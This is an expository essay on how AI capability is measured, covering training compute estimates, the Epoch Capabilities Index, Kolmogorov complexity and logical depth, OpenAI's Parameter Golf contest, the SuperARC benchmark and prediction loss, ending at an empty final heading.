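# Measures of AI Capability and Their Relation to Training Compute

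## What is measured, and what it costs to produce an AI system

An AI system's capability is what it can do, including which questions it can answer, which programs it can write, and how long a task it can finish without help. Researchers cannot measure capability directly, so they estimate it from quantities such as test scores, accuracy at predicting text, and the amount of computation used in training. Forecasters project these quantities into the future, and lawmakers have used training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

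Two systems can rank differently depending on which of these quantities is used. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations in its training, though the exact figures are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 150 to GPT-4.5's 137. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes this index, which gives each model a single score fitted to its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The 13-point gain came in six months, while the 11-point gain from the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-4.5 took almost two years.

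Another pair of models shows the same reversal, with firmer numbers. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a tenth as much for DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI. Yet the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 136.5 on the index and the Llama model scores 127.7, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores 139, barely above DeepSeek-V3, though Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

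A claim that AI is improving fast therefore means little without a stated measure. What the measure leaves out also matters, because a developer can often lower one cost of a system by raising another.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training is the process of setting the parameters.

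Developers train an AI system in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through the network and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but is not yet an assistant. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole sequence for six open models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. In a middle stage, they continued the same training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, in passages that grew to 512,000 tokens.

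Post-training turns the base model into a reasoning model, an assistant or an agent, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and an update to the parameters makes successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model in this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The copies practiced in environments such as a search engine or a simulated user. The team then merged the copies' parameters into a single model, which took minutes, and finished with training on demonstrations. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a similar process, but its last step was to combine the specialists by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output probabilities of others.

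The balance between pretraining and post-training explains GPT-5's odd position. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold at equal performance, though this estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI apparently took this approach with GPT-5, applying heavy post-training to a smaller model.

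### Counting training compute

For a standard network, a short formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, calculates two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses this split.

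Take as an example a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the middle-sized Llama 3. Each token costs 6 × 70 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, the figure that *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* also reaches, and the whole run costs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula's estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model closely matches the total Meta published. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times as much as the example model.

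*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars by dividing them by a chip's actual speed and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. Its reference chip, Nvidia's H800, performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% of that peak, the example model needs about 5.9 million chip-hours, which cost $9 million to $18 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

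The approximation leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted computation was typically under 10% of the total for the models in the GPT-3 paper, but its share grows with passage length, and the omission becomes serious when training on passages of several hundred thousand tokens.

Many current models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP; using the full parameter count would overstate this by a factor of 33. A model with more parameters can also take less compute to train. The largest K2-Horizon model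 has 375 billion parameters, but only about 23.6 billion are active, and its pretraining took roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family took twice as much because it uses all its parameters on every token and trained on more text.

For many closed models, outsiders know neither N nor D. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two ways to estimate training compute without them. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilization rate, typically 30–50% for large runs. The other infers compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute and scores are both public. The second method is crude, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own check. For a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it gave 2.0 × 10^25, about three times the true figure. Because these estimates are derived from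 scores, using them to study how scores depend on compute is circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

### What else a system costs

The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the example model cover only the final training run. A full account of producing a system would have six entries:

1. the final training run;
2. experiments, failed runs and models that the developer never releases;
3. training data and training environments;
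4. earlier models from which the new one learned;
5. the work of researchers and engineers;
6. the search, often by other people over many years, that found the method.

Developers run experiments before the final training run because mistakes at full scale are expensive. The K2 Team used smaller models to fit its learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each update, and chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs made up only about 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

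Developers now use compute to produce training data as well as to train on it. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, a share that Epoch AI, writing with staff of Google DeepMind, calls relatively extreme. Reinforcement learning needs environments, tasks and scoring rules, and developers now use models to generate these too. It may also need reward models, separate networks that grade answers and must themselves be trained. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation as training compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not, so the same model can have a different official compute total under each.

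Developing a model can depend heavily on compute already used to train earlier ones. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute, but this was possible only because Google had already trained BERT. Developers who start from someone else's finished model also rely on earlier compute. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a coding system whose developers continued the training of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's database adds the compute of such a starting model to the total, but its estimates normally leave out the compute behind synthetic data. Laboratories with less compute have good reason to build on others' work, and Epoch AI lists copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' output among the main ways to catch up. A follower's low FLOP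 count is therefore weak evidence that the leader could have built its model with as little compute.

FLOP counts do not include the work of the people who design a model, write its software and prepare its data. If AI agents take over part of that work, some of the cost moves from wages to computing, but that computing is still not part of the final training run.

The compute used to find a model's methods is the hardest part to estimate. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 techniques behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design both models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for a single training run in the paper that introduced it, but less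 than a hundred-thousandth of the example model's compute. A quarter of the techniques needed negligible compute because they only rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because they omit unpublished failures, later tests at larger scale and all the earlier research on which each technique builds.

Run-time compute should be counted separately from training compute because it recurs with every use of a system. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, as in EleutherAI's version of the formula, so the example model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and each token adds to the compute used. The extra compute improves performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answers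 48% correctly and its reasoning model o1, at a high setting, 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, with additional training that used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain came from that training and part from longer reasoning at run time, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Five measures

Arguments about the pace of AI progress draw mainly on five measures. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces a system. Prediction loss is how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, averaged per token, so lower is better. Training compute, the quantity in the formula above, is the number of FLOP used in training, counting only the final run unless stated otherwise. Data efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a fixed level of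 performance. Test scores record how many tasks in a set a system gets right, and an index such as the ECI combines many scores into one number.

Training compute is the only one of the five measures that counts the computation used to produce a system. Data efficiency counts the amount of data used, but not the expense of producing that data. The other three describe the finished system, so they can improve whether the cost of production rises, falls or stays the same.

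| Measure | Unit | Production costs it counts | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits | None | Not counted |
| Prediction loss | Bits (or similar units) per token | None | Not counted |
| Training compute | FLOP | The final run; under some rules, also a starting model or synthetic data | Not counted |
| Data efficiency | Examples or tokens | The quantity of training data, but not the cost of producing it | Not counted |
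| Test scores | Percentage correct, or points on an index | None | Affects the score; visible only if the tester reports it |

Because run-time compute affects scores, careful testers set a limit on it. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it allowed 500,000 or one million tokens on its agent tests, counted using its own weighting. The choice of tests also affected the result. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as American models then two months old. On the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, some of which are not public, it performed at the level of GPT-5, then about eight months old.

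## Description length: how short a capable program can be

The description length of a system is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it. The measure applies to anything a computer can store, such as a text, an image or the parameters of a neural network. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at the idea separately in the 1960s, and mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity. It matters in arguments about AI because some capable systems seem to have very short descriptions. However, Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, and a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run.

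### Kolmogorov complexity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), write the definition as

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of bits, p is a program that outputs x, l(p) is the program's length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs p. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string of a trillion random coin flips almost certainly has no much shorter description, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard bound that, among strings of a given length, at most one in 2^c has a complexity more than c bits below that length. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

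The choice of reference machine changes a string's complexity by a limited amount. If a program q makes machine B imitate machine A, then any program for A also works on B with q in front of it. Moving from A to B therefore adds at most l(q) bits, the length of q, to the complexity of any string. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts that Kolmogorov thought reasonable machines would give nearly the same complexity for *War and Peace*. For a string of fifty bits, though, l(q) can exceed the complexity itself, and then the choice of machine can determine the result. Some machines are also unsuitable as a reference even though they can compute everything. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the example of a machine that accepts only programs written out twice in a row, which doubles every complexity.

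No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a program of c bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. This new program needs the original c bits, a few more for the loop, and about 30 to write the number one billion. If c is well below a billion, the new program is shorter than a billion bits but prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If c is larger, replacing one billion with a large enough number leads to the same contradiction.

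Upper bounds are easier to obtain. If a program outputs x, then K(x) is at most that program's length. One can also run every program up to a certain length for a limited number of steps, keep the shortest that prints x, and repeat with a higher limit. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses this procedure to show that the estimates eventually fall to the true value. But nobody can tell in general when they have reached it, and Vitányi shows that for any fixed number of steps, the estimate is badly wrong for infinitely many strings. In practice, a figure for how short a capable program can be is therefore an upper bound, equal to the length of the shortest one found so far.

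### Two-part codes

When the object is a body of data, it often helps to split the description into a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has M. For example, a plain list of a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time takes 1,000,000 bits. Stating the 90% figure takes perhaps 10 bits, and a code that uses fewer bits for likely runs of heads can then record the flips in about 469,000. A model that memorized every flip would reduce L(D | M) to zero, but stating the model would take a million bits. Minimizing L(M) + L(D | M) therefore penalizes models that are too crude as well as those that merely store their data.

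For a language model, L(M) is the length of its parameters, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's predictions. Better predictions reduce that number, so prediction loss is also a code length.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity to define intelligence itself. In their framework an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives observations and rewards in return. They scale the rewards so that the total in any environment cannot exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, summed over all computable environments of this kind:

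Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest description, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that remembers which actions led to reward after which observations would rank higher.

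The formula applies K only to the environment and has no term for the length of the agent's program, its running time or the compute used to train it. Legg and Hutter left these out deliberately. They accept that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well, and they argue that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. They note that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as an important but separate research goal. This is a reasonable way to define capability, but it means that Υ does not measure the resources needed to build or run an agent.

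AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, is an extreme case. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits in a few lines of mathematics, yet no computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that computable approximations exist and improve with more compute. Brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute to improve steadily. The report also cautions against comparing AIXI with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data. Its proper counterpart is the model's architecture and training procedure.

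Υ is incomputable, and it has two other weaknesses as a practical measure. First, changing the reference machine changes the weights, which may change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, while Genewein and colleagues allow that it may matter in practice. Second, the weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for the definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a test. One natural approach is to generate environment programs at random and average an agent's results over the sample.

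### The weights and the script

The example model from the previous section has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the trained parameters, or weights, fill a file of about 140 GB, or 1.12 × 10^12 bits. Ordinary compression software shortens such a file only modestly. But because the weights are the output of a training run, anyone who has the training data can also describe them with the training script and a random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. The script and seed might take 100 kB, or 800,000 bits. This description is 1.4 million times shorter than the file, but recovering the weights from it requires repeating the entire training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

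The example assumes that training is deterministic, meaning that the same script, seed and data always give exactly the same weights. Real runs often are not deterministic. Thousands of chips may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and because each addition is rounded, a different order gives slightly different weights. The script then describes a family of similar models, and specifying one of them would require recording every such variation. The script also relies on software libraries and on the arithmetic of a particular chip, which count here as part of the reference machine. Including them in the description might add a few gigabytes.

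Taking the training data as given matters much more. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens make 60 TB of text. Even if a very good compressor reduced this to one bit per byte, it would take up 7.5 TB, more than fifty times as much as the weights. If the description has to include the data, the 140 GB of weights is by far the shorter of the two.

A trained model can have a short description if a short program can generate its training data. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports on a model trained only on synthetic samples, with no human text. If training is deterministic, the training script, the sample generator and a seed fully describe the model's weights. When the model starts reading Wikipedia in any of six languages, including English, Hindi and Korean, it needs eight bits to encode each byte, the same as storing the text uncompressed. After a million bytes, it needs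 only 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language and its writing system. Its knowledge of each language comes from the million bytes it has read, so a full description of what it can do at that point must include them.

*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a short program that simulates 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, makes them compete and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of the program, because the program is a description of it. A few million random changes to the organism would sharply raise its complexity without making it more capable. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do and to how much computation produced it.

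### Measures that count time

In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a cost that includes running time:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log2 t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. Counting one FLOP as one step, the example model's training run adds log2(6.3 × 10^24), or about 82 bits, to the 800,000 bits of the script. That is about as much as ten characters of code. A run a thousand times larger would add only ten more bits.

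| Description of the example model's weights | Length in bits | Steps to produce the weights | Levin's cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 140 GB file | 1.12 × 10^12 | About 10^12 | 1.12 × 10^12 + 40 |
| Script and seed, with the data given | 800,000 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 800,082 |

By Levin's cost, the file would become the cheaper description only if training took more than 2 to the power of a trillion steps.

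The logarithm comes from a search problem. A search can run all programs in parallel, giving each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. It then completes program p after about 2^l(p) × t(p) steps, and the logarithm of that product is l(p) + log2 t(p). Levin's measure therefore reflects how hard it is to find an object by blind search, where one more bit of program adds as much difficulty as doubling the running time. This works well for small puzzles. The C-Test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo, uses Levin's measure to grade the difficulty of letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

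Another option is to limit running time and ask for the shortest program that finishes within the limit. Suppose again that the training data are given, and that the only candidates are the two descriptions in the table. The shortest program is then 140 GB for any limit between about 10^12 and 6.3 × 10^24 steps, and 100 kB for any higher limit. Compute affects this measure by determining which descriptions are available, but the result is still a length.

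To measure the time itself, Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in the 1980s. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is a margin chosen in advance:

depth(x, s) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and l(p) ≤ K(x) + s }

An object is deep only if all of its near-shortest descriptions take a long time to run. A trillion zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them about as fast as possible. Random coin flips are also shallow because their shortest description is essentially a list, which prints quickly. With the data given, the example weights appear to be deep, because the only known short description takes 6.3 × 10^24 steps and the fast one is a trillion bits longer.

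Logical depth comes closest to measuring the compute behind a model, but nobody can establish it for a real model because it depends on K. A more efficient script of similar length that produced the same weights would lower the figure, and a much shorter script that ran far longer could raise it. Depth also does not measure capability, since a botched training run of the same size could produce useless weights that are just as deep. Copying the weights avoids the training run but does not change their depth.

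### Parameter Golf

K is incomputable, but contests can compare only the programs that people submit. OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from March 18 to April 30, 2026. It limited the weights and training code to a combined 16 MB, and training to ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Everyone used the same training and validation text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The score was prediction loss in bits per byte. In ten minutes, the chips could perform at most about 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the example model's training compute.

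In terms of a two-part code, the contest limited L(M) to 128 million bits and scored L(D | M). OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte by the deadline. OpenAI later accepted an entry at 1.057. At 1.058, a model saves nearly seven bits per byte of uncompressed text, so the total savings match the size of the 16 MB file after about 18 MB of text.

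Some of the gains came from describing the model more compactly. Storing each weight in six bits instead of eight freed about 4 MB, which participants used to widen the layers and add two more. Other gains came from using more computation instead of more bytes. Many participants ran the same layers several times, which makes a network deeper without adding bytes but takes extra computation for each repeat. One of the largest early gains, 0.032 bits per byte, came from giving an unchanged model more of the preceding text for each prediction, which took 16 times as many forward passes. Another popular technique was to keep training the model during the evaluation, on text it had already predicted. The caps on file size and training time do not cover this run-time compute.

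Late in the contest, some participants mixed the network's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short sequences. Among the 429 submissions below 1.10, those that used one version of this method scored 0.080 better on average, while most other techniques no longer showed an advantage. This is only a correlation, and it is fragile because OpenAI verified the scores of only 61 of the submissions Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected. They also excluded 48 scores below 0.9 because they suspected that validation text had leaked into the models.

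*MicroNet for Efficient Language Modeling* (2020) describes a 2019 challenge in which entries had to reach a set level of prediction accuracy. The organizers then scored them on parameter storage plus the number of operations at run time. The score did not include training compute.

Neither contest counted the cost of finding a good entry. A ten-minute run in Parameter Golf uses 1.3 chip-hours, which would cost $2 to $4 at the rental prices used earlier for the similar H800. Participants had access to $1 million in sponsored computing credits, enough for at least 250,000 such runs, and the vast majority of them mentioned using AI coding agents. A separate track kept the 16 MB cap but, according to Mintlify, admitted entries that exceeded the ten-minute limit. Its best score was only 1.12, but the track was meant for experimental approaches, so this does not show that extra training time was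 useless.

### SuperARC

SuperARC tests whether a model can find short descriptions itself. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. They sorted the correct answers into three types and combined them into a score between 0 and 1:

φ = δ1 × ρ1 + δ2 × ρ2 / 10 + δ3 × ρ3 / 100

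ρ1 is the share of answers that give a genuine formula, ρ2 the share that list the positions of the ones, and ρ3 the share that print the sequence. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the answers become simpler relative to the sequences. GPT-4.5 scored 0.042, the best result of any language model. It got this score by listing positions every time, with δ2 = 0.419. A model that always prints the sequence cannot score above 0.01. Many newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.000 because all their answers were wrong.

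Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around humans. They compare the models with their own method, which they list with a perfect score of 1.000. It runs a very large number of tiny programs and treats a short string as simple if many of them output it. It splits longer strings into pieces and combines the results. But they also use this method to estimate complexity for the grading, and they say that it excels by design. They also list it on the same line of the results as AIXI, which no computer can run.

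The method's theoretical basis is also in dispute. It relies on a theorem that a string's complexity equals, to within a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that a random program outputs it. Vitányi, writing about earlier work by Hector Zenil, who co-wrote SuperARC, argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities being estimated are below about 20 bits. The error could then be several times larger than the complexity being estimated.

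The scoring also divides the value of printing a sequence by 100, even when printing is the best possible answer. This is the case for many short sequences, because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A failed attempt at a real formula earns less credit than a copy. Any recent language model can easily copy a short row of digits, and several older models did so on every question. The newer models' zeros therefore probably reflect failed attempts at real formulas more than a loss of ability.

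Scores rose when the researchers added sequences of ordinary integers. They attribute the rise to memorized formulas, so they base the main ranking on binary sequences. They may be right, but models that had learned to recognize real patterns would also do better on integers, and the published scores are consistent with both explanations. GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5 on SuperARC but above it on the ECI. Given how SuperARC grades answers, its ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5 is the less capable model.

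## Prediction loss: how well a model compresses unseen text

A language model can compress text, because a standard coding method can use the model's probabilities to encode the text in a file that the same model can decode. Prediction loss is the length of that file divided by the number of tokens in the text. In a two-part code, the file's length is L(D | M), the length of the data D when encoded using the model M.

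Developers have used loss for years to guide their training runs, mostly in private. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on this measure. Anthropic responded on December 4 with a curve for its own models and a list of reservations.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a model has read "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses this example to explain the calculation. Look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate", take its negative natural logarithm, do the same for every other token in the text, and average the results:

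loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

Here n is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, 1/2 adds 0.69, and 1/100 adds 4.61. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01, the loss is 1.41, and the last token accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

The model's probability for the whole text is p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n, which is 0.0036 for the four tokens. The loss uses logarithms to turn this product into a sum.

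Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to compress the text into a file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The last segment is as wide as the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, and any number inside it identifies the entire text. Writing down such a number takes at most about two bits more than −log2 of the segment's width. For the four tokens, a width of 0.0036 gives 8.1 bits, so ten bits are enough. A receiver with the same model can use the number to rebuild the segments and recover the tokens one by one.

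On a long text the two extra bits are negligible, so the length of the file is the sum of −log2 p_i. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem implies that no other code has a shorter average length if the model's probabilities are the true ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) relies on this theorem to treat a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

Dividing a loss in natural-logarithm units by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits. OpenAI gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91, which is 1.31 bits per token. A more recent OpenAI model reached about 0.76, or 1.10 bits per token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The perplexity is 2.48 for GPT-4 and 2.14 for the more recent model.

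The small change per token adds up over a text. The newer model encodes 1,000 tokens of code in about 216 fewer bits than GPT-4, which means it gives the correct text a probability about 10^65 times higher.

### The prequential code

A file made in this way is useless to a receiver who lacks the trained model. For the example model of the earlier sections, that means another 140 GB of weights. A prequential code, whose name joins "predictive" and "sequential", avoids sending them. Sender and receiver start with the same training script and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of training text with the untrained network's predictions. Both sides then train on that batch, which leaves them with identical, slightly better networks, and the sender encodes the second batch with the new predictions. They continue until the data run out. The total length is

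L = l(script) + Σ −log2 p(x_i | network trained on x_1 … x_(i−1))

where x_i is the i-th batch. If the run uses each token only once, the sum is the area under the training curve, whereas the loss that developers normally quote is the height of a curve at its end.

The early batches take many bits to encode because an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each of the first tokens takes about 17 bits. If the example model's loss averaged 2.0 nats per token over its whole run, the code for its 15 trillion training tokens would come to about 5.4 TB. The script would add 100 kB. With deterministic training, the receiver would end up with both the data and the trained weights, so about 5.4 TB is enough to describe both in full.

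This code is also longer when a model learns slowly. Suppose two models each train on a trillion tokens. One averages 5 bits per token over its first billion tokens and then settles at 2, while the other averages 5 bits over its first 100 billion before settling at 2. The slower learner's code is about 37 GB longer, even though the two final losses are identical.

Some Parameter Golf entries kept training on validation text after predicting it, so their scores were in effect prequential code lengths for that text. The prequential code does not count computation, so a method that learned faster by spending ten times as many FLOP on each token would get the shorter code. Code lengths also aren't comparable between developers, because each developer's code describes different training data. To compare models, developers need a fixed text that none of the models was trained on.

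### Tokenizers, test texts and the unknown floor

Even on a fixed text, loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. If a model compresses 1,000 bytes of code to 328 bits and the tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. If a different tokenizer produces 330 tokens and the code compresses equally well, the loss is 0.69. That difference of 0.22 is larger than OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.91 to 0.76. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.328 bits per byte in both cases.

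In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) says that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A comparison that ignores this difference would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy. Tokenizers also change within one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the test code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

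The test text must also be new to the model, because a model can predict memorized text almost perfectly. This rules out much of the public web, since copies of any popular page may be in the training data. OpenAI therefore tests on its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" text because the company knows it is not in circulation. Staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all the company's code. Because the code is private, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

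A code test also covers only one kind of text, so adding more code to the training data will lower the loss on it even if the model predicts other text no better. Loss is an average over all tokens, so frequent, easy ones such as brackets and indentation get much of the weight, while the few that determine whether a program works may have little effect on the result.

Finally, no model can bring the loss to zero. The expected loss has two parts:

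loss = H + excess

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, since a programmer could have chosen another variable name or written another comment. The excess, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional length due to the model's errors. Only the excess can fall. Nobody knows H for computer code, so we don't know what share of the excess the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed. It would be almost half if H were 0.60 and about a quarter if H were 0.30. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the best result so far gives an upper bound but doesn't show how far below it the true value lies.

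### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

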